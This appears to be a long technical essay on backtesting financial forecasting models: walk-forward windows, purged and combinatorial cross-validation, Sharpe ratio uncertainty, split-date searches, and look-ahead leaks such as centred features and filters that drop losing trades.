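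*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) used this design to compare nine kinds of neural network on 12 currencies, cryptocurrencies and share indices. Each asset had 21,000 hourly windows for training, 4,500 for validation and 4,500 for testing. On average, the networks predicted the direction of the price correctly 50.08% of the time, barely better than chance.

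*Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* (2026) splits its data by date, with 2013–2018 for training, 2019–2020 for validation and 2021–2025 for testing. It uses the daily 20-day windows of an earlier study but replaces that study's random split between training and validation. The drawback of a single holdout is that the model becomes outdated. The newest training data are two years old when the test begins and seven years old when it ends, and few traders would wait that long to retrain.

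An expanding window keeps the model up to date:

1. Choose the first test date and a refitting interval, such as a month.
2. Fit the model on every earlier row whose label is already known.
3. Forecast until the next refit and store the forecasts.
4. Add the rows whose labels have become known, refit, and continue to the end of the data.
5. Calculate the score from all the stored forecasts.

Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, forecast the monthly exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars. They fitted their models on the 95 months to November 2024 and forecast December. Then they added December to the training data and forecast January, and so on for 18 months.

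A rolling window follows the same steps but drops the oldest rows at each refit, so the amount of training data stays constant. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) trains on 252 days, tests on the next 63, and then moves both windows forward by 63 days. This gives 34 tests in a ten-year sample.

| Test year | Expanding window | Three-year rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2015–2020 | 2018–2020 |
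| 2022 | 2015–2021 | 2019–2021 |
| 2023 | 2015–2022 | 2020–2022 |

### More data or more recent data?

Suppose a model has only one thing to estimate, an asset's average daily return, and does so by averaging the latest n days. Returns vary around the true average with standard deviation σ. The true average also drifts, moving each day by an independent random step with standard deviation δ. For a reasonably long window, the expected squared error of the estimate is about

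σ²/n + δ²n/3.

A longer window reduces the error from noise, σ²/n, but increases the error from drift, δ²n/3. The total is smallest when

n = √3 × σ/δ.

If σ is 1% and the true average, expressed as an annual return, typically drifts by 5 percentage points over a year, the best window is about 1,390 days, or five and a half years. If it drifts by 10 points, the best window is half as long. Without drift, it is best to use the whole history, as an expanding window does.

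Nobody knows δ in advance, so researchers have to compare windows on real data. Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* summarises a study by Minghui Chen, Matthias Hanauer and Tobias Kalsbach in which an expanding window earned 0.20% a month more than a rolling one. Nonlinear models beat ordinary linear regression only under certain conditions, one of which was an expanding window.

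Recent data can matter too. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) forecasts share returns from images of price charts. With a model frozen before 2001, the Sharpe ratio of an equally weighted portfolio fell from 8.49 in 2001–2009 to 4.41 in 2018–2025. Retraining on 1993–2007 raised the ratio for 2010–2025 from 5.51 to 6.79, so the model's age explains part of the decline. (Ratios this high are a poor guide to real profits, and the retrained model probably had more data as well as newer data.)

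A fair comparison uses the same test dates for both windows. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) does this with five test blocks for each of 11 stocks. For Apple shares with a one-day horizon, the expanding window has 4,453 training rows before the last block, while the rolling window always has 252. However, each block lasts about four years and the model is not retrained during it, so even the rolling window is out of date for most of the test. This weakens the comparison.

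### Tuning inside the training period

In a walk-forward test, the researcher must also choose the model's settings without using later data. *The Quarter-Hour Effect* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency futures, repeats this choice at every monthly refit. It fits a lasso with each candidate penalty on the first 80% of the previous six months of data and picks the penalty with the lowest squared error on the last 20%. It then refits the lasso on all six months and forecasts the next month. The procedure runs 40 times, from July 2021 to October 2024.

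Refitting the chosen model on the whole window puts the newest data back into training, but it takes extra computation and doesn't suit every model. Early stopping, for example, needs held-out data, and the refit leaves none. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) leaves year Y−1 out of training instead. It trains on data up to year Y−2, uses year Y−1 to choose the model, and tests on year Y.

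*Information Flow and Market Risk* uses less computation by choosing the settings only once, on the first 252 observations, which it reserves for this purpose. This avoids look-ahead bias, but by the last test block the settings are based on market data that is many years old.

### Which rows to remove at the boundary

A row can be older than the test period and still have a label that nobody knew when the test began. Li states the rule for a model that forecasts at time t. With a label horizon of H periods, a row from time s is usable only if

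s + H ≤ t.

Suppose the label is the return over the next 20 trading days and the test begins on Tuesday 2 January 2024. The researcher fits the model after the market closes on Friday 29 December, the last trading day before the test. The American stock market was open on 20 days in December 2023.

| Row | Trading days before the test | Returns in the label | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 21 | 1 December to 29 December | Train |
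| 1 December 2023 | 20 | 4 December to 2 January | Remove |
| 15 December 2023 | 10 | 18 December to 17 January | Remove |
| 29 December 2023 | 1 | 2 January to 30 January | Remove |
| 2 January 2024 | 0 | 3 January to 31 January | Test |

The researcher has to drop all 20 rows from December, because each one's label includes at least one January return. The last usable row is 30 November, whose label became complete on the day the researcher fitted the model. Fitting the model after the close on 2 January would also make the 1 December row usable, which is why some descriptions give the gap as 19 days and others as 20.

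The gap matters most when the researcher refits often. Without it, the label for 29 December shares returns with the labels of the first 19 test days, out of 252 in a year-long test block but only 21 in a month-long one. Suppose daily returns are unpredictable and a model always forecasts the last training label. The true correlation between its forecasts and the outcomes is zero, but without the gap, the measured correlation over many refits would be 0.45 if the researcher refitted every 21 days and 0.04 if they refitted every 252 days.

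Removing these rows does little harm in a walk-forward test, because a later refit includes them once their labels are complete. The same gap is needed between the training and validation data, or the validation score will favour settings that exploit the overlap. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) makes the gap at least as long as the label horizon and applies it to the training data and the data used to calibrate the forecasts.

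Features in the test set can use prices from before the train-test boundary without causing look-ahead bias. For example, a 60-day moving average for 2 January 2024 uses prices back to 6 October 2023, and most of those days are also in the training data. A trader on 2 January would have known all these prices and would have trained the model on the same history.

*AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) recommends a gap before each test partly because features can have long lookbacks. A gap for this purpose makes the test rows less similar to the training rows, but it does not remove any look-ahead bias. With a 250-day lookback, the gap would exclude about a year of the most relevant training data. *Information Flow and Market Risk* points out that an embargo after the test block is also unnecessary in a walk-forward test, because later observations are never used to fit an earlier model.

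### A thirty-year test with yearly refitting

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, combine an expanding training window with a rolling validation window. They forecast the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 American stocks with 920 predictors, using data from 1957 to 2016. The last 30 years are the test period. They refit their models once a year because most of the predictors change annually.

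| Forecast year | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1957–1974 | 1975–1986 |
| 1988 | 1957–1975 | 1976–1987 |
| 2016 | 1957–2003 | 2004–2015 |

"Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning" avoids cross-validation to keep the data in time order. To forecast 1987, it fits each candidate version of a model on 1957–1974, chooses the one with the lowest error on 1975–1986, and uses that version for all twelve months of 1987. It then adds 1975 to the training data, moves the validation period forward by a year, and repeats the process to forecast 1988.

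Choosing the settings again each year changed the models substantially. The elastic net, a linear regression that can drop predictors, typically kept fewer than five predictors in the first ten years of the test and between 20 and 40 after 2000. Tuning it only once, in 1986, would probably have left it too simple for the later data.

The drawback of the long validation period is that the training data are old. Gu and colleagues estimate the parameters from the training data alone, so the forecasts for 1987 rely on relationships from 1974 and earlier. Even so, a neural network with three hidden layers had an R² of 0.40% on monthly returns, compared with −3.46% for an ordinary regression on all 920 predictors. A long-short portfolio that was based on neural-network forecasts and gave larger companies more weight had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35.

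Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, follow this design closely but train on data right up to the forecast. Their initial training rows run from January 1963 to December 1986. The last label is the return for January 1987, and the first forecast is for February. Monthly labels don't overlap, so Peng and Wang drop no rows at the boundary. They have no separate validation period, and stop training when the error on the latest five years of training data stops improving. The model has already trained on those years, so this error is a weak warning of overfitting.

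*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) refits more often and leaves a much wider gap. It ranks shares by expected return, mainly over the next 20 trading days but also over 60 and 90 days.

| | Gu and colleagues | Peng and Wang | *When Alpha Breaks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label horizon | One month | One month | Mainly 20 trading days |
| Test period | 1987–2016 | February 1987 to December 2023 | February 2016 to February 2025 |
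| Refitting | Yearly | Yearly | About monthly |
| Age of newest training row at a refit | About 12 years | One month | About 110 trading days |
| Final holdout | None | None | 14 months, scored once |

The 110-day gap in *When Alpha Breaks* covers the 20-day label plus 90 days after the last label is complete. Only the 20 days are needed to prevent overlap, so the other 90 leave the model with about four months less usable data. The final holdout is more valuable. The researchers froze every setting using earlier data and then scored the period from 2024 onward only once, which protects the result against repeated changes to the model.

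### How much can one test path show?

A chronological test produces one sequence of results from one history. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) tests its main portfolio on just two years, the falling market of 2022 and the recovery of 2023. The contrast between these years makes the test more demanding, but they contain only one fall and one recovery.

Overlapping labels can make a test look larger than it is. Five years contain about 1,260 trading days but only 63 non-overlapping 20-day periods. If a model has no skill and the 63 outcomes are independent, its accuracy has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so it could easily score 55% by chance. Scoring the overlapping labels as well improves the precision only a little.

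The exchange-rate study has an even smaller test set, with 18 monthly forecasts. Linear regression beat a random walk by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.007). Yet Agyekum and colleagues report that the random walk had a lower average percentage error than any of the machine-learning models. With so few months, one or two large errors can determine which model scores better.

The uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio is easy to approximate. Over T years, an average annual return has a standard error of σ/√T, where σ is the annual volatility. Dividing by σ gives a standard error for the annual Sharpe ratio of about

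1/√T.

This assumes independent returns and ignores the error in estimating volatility, which is small for daily data unless the ratio is very high.

| Length of test | Standard error | 95% interval if the ratio is 0.5 | 95% interval if the ratio is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.45 | −0.38 to 1.38 | 0.12 to 1.88 |
| 20 years | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.56 to 1.44 |

The documentation for SharpeR, an R package, gives a similar figure, a standard error of 0.46 for a Sharpe ratio of 1.3 estimated from 1,200 daily returns (a little under five years). A strategy with an observed ratio of 0.5 needs more than 15 years of returns for the ratio to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

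More frequent refitting does not reduce this uncertainty. The 34 quarterly tests in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cover eight and a half years, so a Sharpe ratio for the whole period has a standard error of about 0.34, compared with about 2 for a single quarter.

Serial correlation in monthly returns can also inflate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio, by as much as 65% according to Lo's *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (2002). The usual method of annualizing a monthly ratio, multiplying it by √12, is correct only in special cases.

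Even a 30-year test may be too short to show which of two strategies is better. Gu and colleagues reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.77 for a strategy that adjusted its holding of the S&P 500 using neural-network forecasts, compared with 0.51 for holding the index. If the two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.5, the difference of 0.26 would have a standard error of about 0.18.

Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, revisited this setting with a method that also allows for error in the estimated forecasts. None of their market-timing strategies significantly beat any benchmark, but the strongest long-short portfolios did. They estimate the Sharpe ratio an investor would achieve by knowing the true expected returns given the predictors, rather than the profit of one fitted model. Their result therefore supports the value of the predictors more directly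 than the value of any particular trading system.

A single holdout is especially risky if the researcher can keep changing the model. Maggiolo and Szehr (2023), in *Overfitting in portfolio optimization*, found that neural-network portfolios commonly get high scores on a single holdout, which they call a "fata morgana", or mirage. They then used a combinatorial form of cross-validation to vary both the holdout period and the assets. Some networks beat an equal-weight portfolio, but none of the almost 30 models was consistently better than a simple rule that minimises variance without short selling.

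### Searching over split dates

A researcher who can choose the split date has another way to find a good result by luck. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2011) studies a regression that adds a useless predictor to a simpler benchmark. The researcher refits both models on an expanding window and tests whether the larger one has lower errors on later data. With a fixed split date, a 5% test wrongly favours the larger model 5% of the time.

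If the researcher tries every split date between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample and reports the best one, the error rate rises to 14.8%. With five useless predictors it is nearly 22%. Searching only between 80% and 90% still gives an error rate above 10%.

Late split dates probably cause more trouble because they leave little test data. Moving the split from 80% to 85% of the way through the data removes a quarter of the test period, which can change the result considerably, whereas moving it from 10% to 15% removes less than 6%.

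A test with a late split is also less likely to detect a real effect. In one of Hansen and Timmermann's examples, the test detected a useful model 45% of the time with the split a quarter of the way through the sample, 39% at the halfway point and 33% at three-quarters. With an early split, however, the first forecasts come from a model trained on little data. A neural network may need far more data than Hansen and Timmermann's regressions before it can forecast at all.

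They also used 996 months of data from 1926 to 2008 to test whether the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, helps predict American stock returns. Test periods starting between the early 1950s and the early 1970s generally gave p-values below 0.05 to 0.10, while earlier and later starts did not give significant results. After a full search over split dates, a p-value has to be below 0.013 to be significant at the 5% level. The lowest p-value for the default spread was 0.03, which is not significant by that standard, while the lowest for the dividend yield was below 0.001, which is.

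The simplest safeguard is to fix the split date before seeing any results. Hansen and Timmermann also suggest always reporting the result for a split halfway through the sample, alongside the result for the preferred split. If both results must be significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is at most about 5%, however the researcher chose the preferred date.

The length of a rolling window gives researchers the same freedom. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) re-examines a well-known claim that very complex models can time the stock market. The original study tried training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. The evidence for the claim disappears after correcting for the use of several windows. It also does not hold with an expanding window that starts in 1930 and a test period from 1975 to 2020.

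A final holdout that the researcher scores only once avoids these searches, but it has to be long enough. Over the 14 months in *When Alpha Breaks*, a Sharpe ratio would have a standard error of about 0.93, and a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would lose money about 14% of the time.

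## Do purged and combinatorial cross-validation solve the problem?

A walk-forward test follows a single history, and its earliest forecasts come from models trained on little data. Purged cross-validation uses more of the same history for training by including data from both sides of each test block, and it removes the training rows most likely to leak. This deals with overlapping labels, but the score still does not measure forecasting performance, because the model learns from data recorded after the test block.

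### The purged K-fold algorithm

López de Prado, who developed the method, keeps the rows in time order instead of shuffling them. The procedure is:

1. Sort the rows by date and divide them into K unbroken blocks.
2. Give each row the interval its label spans, from the first return in the label to the last.
3. Hold out one block as the test set.
4. Purge the training data by removing every row whose interval overlaps the interval of any test row.
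5. Apply the embargo by removing a few more training rows just after the test block.
6. Fit the model on the remaining rows, score it on the test block, and repeat for the other blocks.

A training label that runs from a to b overlaps a test label that runs from c to d if

a ≤ d and c ≤ b.

López de Prado implements the embargo by adding h periods to the end of each test label before purging, which replaces d with d + h. He suggests that an h of about 1% of the number of rows is often enough. The test block needs no embargo before it, because a training label that was complete before the test began contains only information available by then.

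Suppose the data are 20 daily rows, from Monday 5 August to Friday 30 August 2024, and each label is the return over the next three trading days. With K = 4, each block is one week. If the test block is the week of 12 August, its labels cover the returns from 13 to 21 August. The embargo is two days, because 1% of 20 rows rounds to zero.

| Training rows | Returns in their labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
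| 5–7 August | 6 to 12 August | Train |
| 8–9 August | 9 to 14 August | Purge |
| 19–20 August | 20 to 23 August | Purge |
| 21–22 August | 22 to 27 August | Embargo |
| 23–30 August | 26 August to 5 September | Train |

Of the 15 rows outside the test block, purging removes four and the embargo two, which leaves nine. Over all four test blocks, the researcher loses 18 of 60 training rows, or 30%. (López de Prado defines the interval by its first and last prices. Labels that share a price but no return then count as overlapping, which costs one more row on each side.)

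Purging and the embargo remove a much smaller share of the training data in a sample of realistic size. With 1,000 daily rows, 20-day labels and five blocks, testing on the middle block removes 38 training rows through purging and ten through the embargo, or 6% of the 800 available.

When every label has the same length, purging leaves the same gap as the h-block methods. It is more useful when lengths vary. In López de Prado's triple-barrier method, a label ends when the price reaches a profit target or a loss limit, or when time runs out, so one label might last two days and the next 20. A fixed gap would have to allow for the longest label, whereas purging removes only the training observations whose labels overlap the test period.

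### Many paths through one history

Combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) holds out several blocks at a time. The researcher divides the data into N groups in time order and tests on every possible choice of k groups, training on the rest after purging and embargo. The number of splits is

C(N, k) = N! / (k!(N − k)!).

Each split tests k of the N groups, so every group is tested (k/N) × C(N, k) times. The researcher can therefore assemble that many complete test paths, each with one set of forecasts for every group. For N = 6 and k = 2, there are 15 splits and 5 paths.

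Suppose the six groups are two-year periods from 2013 to 2024. Following López de Prado's assignment, the first path would combine these forecasts:

| Test period | Also held out | Training periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–24 |
| 2015–16 | 2013–14 | 2017–24 |
| 2017–18 | 2013–14 | 2015–16, 2019–24 |
| 2019–20 | 2013–14 | 2015–18, 2021–24 |
| 2021–22 | 2013–14 | 2015–20, 2023–24 |
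| 2023–24 | 2013–14 | 2015–22 |

The five paths give five Sharpe ratios. If they range from 0.2 to 1.1, the strategy's success depends heavily on which years the model trained on, which a single walk-forward test could not have shown. CPCV also trains every model on about two-thirds of the data and tests on the earliest years, which a walk-forward test uses only for training.

The number of paths depends on how many groups the researcher holds out, and holding out more leaves less data to train each model. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) uses ten groups and holds out eight, with a purge and an embargo of 21 days each. This gives 45 splits and 36 paths, but each model trains on only two groups, about 3.5 years of data on average. Holding out two groups instead would also take 45 splits and would give nine paths, but each model would have four times as much training data before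 purging.

All the paths contain the same market returns, however many paths there are. A fixed rule with nothing to fit, such as buying after every fall of 2%, makes the same trades on every path, so its five Sharpe ratios are identical even though its true Sharpe ratio is uncertain. The spread between paths measures how sensitive a strategy is to its training data, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only one market history.

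Suppose each path's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 0.29, about right for 12 years, and the errors on any two paths have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation between paths would be about 0.13, less than half the real uncertainty. Averaging five paths would reduce the standard error from 0.29 to 0.26, and averaging thousands would hardly reduce it further. A researcher who treated the paths as independent would be far too confident.

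Joining the groups into a path can also cause problems for strategies that carry positions forward. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* warns of similar problems at the boundaries of walk-forward windows for strategies that depend on existing inventory or a trailing stop. On a CPCV path, a different model usually takes over at each boundary, so the researcher has to decide whether the new model inherits the previous one's positions or starts with none.

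### A comparison on simulated markets

The main evidence for CPCV comes from Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024), in *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*. They compared it with ordinary K-fold, purged K-fold and walk-forward testing on simulated markets, using two measures of overfitting. The simulations included randomly varying volatility, sudden price jumps, short bursts of strong drift, and switches between market regimes.

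*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017) proposed a measure of the same name (PBO) because ordinary holdouts tend to be unreliable for choosing investment strategies. To calculate it, the researcher records the returns of every candidate strategy and divides them into an even number of time blocks. For each way of choosing half the blocks, the researcher finds the best strategy on that half and ranks it against the other candidates on the remaining half. PBO is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median. If no strategy has any skill, PBO should average about 50%.

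With 16 blocks there are 12,870 splits, but they are not independent evidence, because two test halves chosen at random share four of their eight blocks on average. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for neglecting the high correlation between its test sets.

The other measure is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which allows for the number of strategies tried. It estimates the probability that the true Sharpe ratio exceeds the one that the best of M useless strategies would be expected to reach by luck. López de Prado gives that threshold as

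SR* = √V × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/M) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Me))],

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies, Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 useless strategies tested over ten years, √V is about 0.32 and the threshold is about 0.80. If the best strategy has a ratio of 1.0 and returns are normal, its deflated Sharpe ratio is only about 74%. Without the allowance for the search, the probability that its true ratio is above zero would appear to be 99.9%.

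Arian and colleagues found that combinatorial purged cross-validation had the lowest probability of backtest overfitting and the best results on the deflated Sharpe ratio. Walk-forward testing was the weakest at preventing false discoveries, and its results varied more over time. Purged and ordinary K-fold cross-validation performed about equally well.

These results show that CPCV gives more stable estimates, but neither measure detects look-ahead bias in them. Suppose one strategy has access to the next day's return. It will be the best on every half of the data, so PBO will be zero, and its deflated Sharpe ratio will be close to 100%. Any leak that persists throughout the sample makes a strategy look consistent, which improves its score on both measures.

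The deflated Sharpe ratio also favours a method that gives different strategies similar scores, because the threshold falls as the variance of those scores falls. CPCV tends to reduce this variance by averaging over many splits, whether or not the averages are correct.

Simulated markets also favour CPCV if they switch between the same few regimes with fixed probabilities, because the earlier and later years are then both a fair sample of what will come next. Training on both sides of the test block gives the model more data about a process that isn't changing. Real markets can enter conditions with no precedent in the sample. A more direct test would compare each method's estimate with the strategy's performance in a later period. Schnaubelt used simulations to make this comparison for other forms of cross-validation, and found that walk-forward tests were more accurate when the relationship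 being modelled kept moving in one direction.

Not all later papers use CPCV. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites the 2024 comparison as favouring CPCV, but calls walk-forward testing the industry standard for realistic trading simulation and uses it for its own results. A walk-forward test with a gap before each test window has the benefit of purging without training on later data.

### How much later data stays in training?

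In the path above, the model used to trade in 2013 was trained only on data from 2017–24. The training data for the 2017–18 model includes the 2020 market crash. Only the last group, 2023–24, has a model trained entirely on past data.

This holds more generally. Each model trains on N − k groups, and any group it is tested on is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among them. The share of group tests with only earlier training data is therefore

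1 / (N − k + 1).

In combinatorial cross-validation with N = 6 groups and k = 2 test groups per split, 6 of the 30 group tests, or one-fifth, train only on earlier groups. In *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation*, one-third of the tests train only on earlier groups and another third only on later ones. Purged K-fold has the same weakness, since only the last of its K blocks follows all the training data.

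Purging removes the returns that training and test labels share, but later training data can still contain information about the market regime during the test block. In the earlier example, the probability of a daily rise was 55% in normal times and 40% during a long decline. Suppose the sample has 1,000 days, the decline runs from day 501 to day 700, and the test block is days 401 to 600. The label is the next day's return, so no labels overlap and purging removes nothing. A 1% embargo removes days 601 to 610, which leaves 90 days of the decline in the training data.

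If a slow-moving feature such as the policy rate identifies the period, a decision tree can learn from those 90 days to predict falls. It is then right on 60% of the test days in the decline and 57.5% of all days in the block. A model trained only on days 1 to 400 would have no basis for predicting falls. It would be right on 40% of the test days in the decline and 47.5% of all days in the block. The ten-point difference across the block is look-ahead bias that the purge and the embargo did not remove.

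Many common features also change too slowly for a short embargo. A 250-day moving average on day 611, the first training day after the embargo, shares 239 of its 250 returns with the one on day 600. Extending the embargo to 250 days would remove that overlap but discard nearly a third of the 800 training rows. The model would still train on later years, and as Li's drifting process showed, no gap removes the information it gets from them.

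The textbook section *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* advises against K-fold backtests, even with techniques that reduce leakage. It says leakage is likely because the training data do not all come before the test data, and that the test still uses only one path of market data.

CPCV can itself provide a rough measure of the effect. With six groups, five models produce forecasts for group 5. One trains on groups 1 to 4, and each of the other four trains on three of those groups plus group 6. All five train on nearly the same number of rows and are tested on the same dates, so the comparison avoids two problems that affected the paired studies. If the four models with later data do much better, the later data are probably helping, although one group is a small sample and the result could be luck.

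### Comparing strategies instead of replaying history

In *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018), López de Prado presents CPCV as a way to use historical data to simulate scenarios that did not happen, rather than as a more accurate replay of the past. He accepts that a walk-forward test, which simulates how a strategy would have performed, has a clear historical interpretation and, with proper purging, no leakage. But he objects that one sequence of events is easy to overfit and may be a poor guide to the future.

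His example is an S&P 500 strategy tested from January 2007. Until March 2009, it would learn from the mix of rallies and falls to take no strong position. The long rally that followed would then dominate its training data, and by 2017 it would mostly forecast rises. If the same events had happened in reverse, the results would have been very different. This is a good reason to test more than one path, but it doesn't show that the historical path is biased, because a trader who started in 2007 would have met the events in that order.

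His argument about backward tests is weaker. He reasons that if data from the future made backtests too optimistic, tests that run backwards through time should systematically beat tests that run forwards, and they do not. But a backward test also has all its training data on one side of the test block. It extrapolates into the past instead of the future, and there is no general reason why it should score higher. The objection to CPCV is about training on both sides at once, and comparing forward and backward tests cannot measure the effect of that.

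He is right that a walk-forward test can be overfitted, as Nikolopoulos's searches on simulated noise showed. Testing the candidates under several market conditions makes it less likely that one is chosen only because it suits a single period. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) makes this argument for trading agents, which learn by trial and error. It rejects walk-forward validation for covering only one market situation, and uses combinatorial cross-validation to estimate the probability that an agent is overfitted.

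CPCV creates new scenarios only by changing which years a model learns from. The test returns are always the ones that occurred, so the method can't show how a strategy would handle a longer recession or a different kind of crash. A realistic market simulation can. López de Prado has himself moved toward simulation. According to LeCompte in *Testing Tactical Investment Rules*, he argued in 2019 that it was better than both walk-forward testing and resampling for testing tactical rules. *The Three Types of Backtests* (Joubert, Sestovic and colleagues, 2024), which López de Prado co-wrote, describes the three approaches as having different strengths and difficulties.

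A backtest can also cover several scenarios without training on future data. *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* favors drawing random subsets of assets and random unbroken periods, then running a walk-forward test on each. Its example draws eight stocks and a two-year period 200 times from a dataset of ten stocks and four years. These tests overlap heavily. On average, two draws share more than six of their eight stocks and about 16 of their 24 months. A larger dataset would give more varied tests.

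Like shuffled cross-validation, using CPCV to choose between strategies is most justified when the candidates are similar. If one candidate gains much more from later data than the others, CPCV could wrongly choose it on every path.

CPCV is most convincing as a way to reject strategies. *The Dangers of Backtesting*, another section of the same textbook, argues that the purpose of a backtest is to discard bad models, not to improve them. Training on later data usually makes a strategy look better, so one that fails on most CPCV paths even with that data is unlikely to do well without it. A strategy that succeeds might have a real signal or be using what it learned from later years. To find out which, the researcher needs a purged walk-forward test on data that wasn't used to choose the strategy.

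## What can still leak after a chronological split, and how can it be detected?

Even a purged walk-forward test can use future information, because splitting the rows doesn't change what they contain. A test row can still include a feature that uses data from after the decision date, a price at which nobody could have traded, or a return that the researcher edited afterwards.

### Five timing errors with the same split

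Zhang and colleagues measured how much such errors add to a backtest's results. They kept the chronological split, the model and the trading rule fixed and introduced one error at a time. They used 186 large Chinese shares as well as the American panel, and tested six types of model year by year from 2016 to 2024. Each day the strategy holds the highest-scoring 10% of shares in equal amounts and pays costs of 0.05% of the amount it trades.

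The clean version uses data up to the close of day t and buys at the next day's open. The five errors are:

- **Centred features:** rolling statistics, such as a moving average, include data from up to three days after day t.
- **Same-day open:** the strategy uses all of day t's data, including the closing price, but buys at day t's open.
- **Full-sample normalisation:** the features are on a scale set by the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset instead of the training data.
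- **Two-sided graph:** some features describe the shares most correlated with a given share, and the correlations come from about six months on either side of the start of the month instead of the year before it.
- **Same-day close:** the strategy buys at the close of day t, a price that its features already include.

The table gives the clean Sharpe ratio at the five-day horizon and the change each error causes. Ridge is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, LightGBM is a version of boosted trees, and a transformer is a neural network that weighs different parts of a sequence. Momentum ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days.

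| Market and model | Clean | Centred features | Same-day open | Full-sample normalisation | Two-sided graph | Same-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ridge | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| US, LightGBM | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| US, graph network | 0.33 | +18.83 | +21.06 | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| US, LSTM | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
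| US, transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.38 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| US, momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| China, ridge | 0.84 | +21.70 | +26.16 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.16 |

Centred features and the same-day open have very large effects on most models. The other three errors changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.31 and 0.48 across both markets and both horizons. The transformer's changes may only reflect the randomness of retraining a neural network, because they varied in sign between markets and horizons, although its gains of up to 0.41 are large relative to its clean score.

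The results are weak because these leaks reveal little about future returns. Full-sample normalisation subtracts one constant from a feature and divides by another, for every share on every day, so it barely changes which shares rank highest. (The leaky scaling in *The Illusion of Alpha* did more harm because its window moved with the date and included the following 16 days.) A two-sided graph shows which shares will move together, but not whether they will rise. Using the same-day close gives the model no information about the return, which starts where the features end, although a real trader could not have acted so quickly.

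### Why two of the errors give away the answer

Suppose the strategy decides on Monday evening and buys at Tuesday's open, and the backtest credits it with the return up to Wednesday's open. The centred features run to Thursday's close, so they already cover that entire return. The model only has to learn to prefer shares whose latest returns are high.

If the backtest enters trades at the same-day open, the strategy buys at Monday's open and earns the return up to Tuesday's open. Its features include Monday's close, so only the overnight move is still unknown.

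Even a small amount of leaked information can greatly inflate a backtest's results. If daily returns are independent, a 20-day return has a correlation of only 1/√20, or 0.22, with the return on its last day. But when the momentum rule ranked shares on a 20-day return that included Monday, and then bought at Monday's open, its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.49 to 5.90.

A Sharpe ratio of 20 means that the average daily return is about 1.26 times its standard deviation. If returns are normal, such a strategy loses money on only one day in ten, so anyone who saw that result would look for a bug. Zhang and colleagues built these two cases to be "oracle-like" and do not present them as typical. Their experiment shows that a chronological split gives no protection against mistimed data, but it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary mistake would inflate the Sharpe ratio. An ordinary mistake might affect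 one feature out of fifty, or shift the data by minutes, and produce a believable Sharpe ratio.

Two common robustness tests, comparing results across years and markets and raising trading costs, would not have exposed even these extreme leaks. With ridge regression, each error raised the Sharpe ratio in all nine years and in both markets. When Zhang and colleagues raised trading costs to 0.5%, the American Sharpe ratio at the five-day horizon fell to −2.43 without leakage but stayed above 14 with either leak.

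### Filters that remove losing trades

More believable leaks have appeared in published options research. In *Too Good to Be True*, Duarte, Jones and colleagues found look-ahead bias in the trading strategies of three influential papers. Rice Business' *When Research Promises the Impossible, Investors Pay the Price* describes one paper that reported average returns of more than 3% a day. The strategy chose which options to trade at the start of the day, but its liquidity filter used each contract's average price over that whole day.

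An example shows why such a filter raises returns. Two options each cost 1.00 at the open. One rises steadily to 1.50 and the other falls steadily to 0.50, so their average prices are 1.25 and 0.75. Buying both earns nothing. If the researcher drops every option with an average price below 0.80, only the rising one remains and the return is 50%.

Most of the profit disappeared when Duarte and colleagues used only information available before trading. LeCompte, in *Look-ahead Bias in Option Trading Backtests*, gives figures from the October 2023 version of their paper:

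| Strategy | Period | Monthly return as published, replicated | Monthly return without look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on company profitability | January 2012 to June 2020 | 2.27% | 0.10% |
| Providing liquidity in call options | January 1996 to April 2016 | 1.52% | 0.19% |

These are average returns before trading costs, so even the small remainders may not have been profitable.

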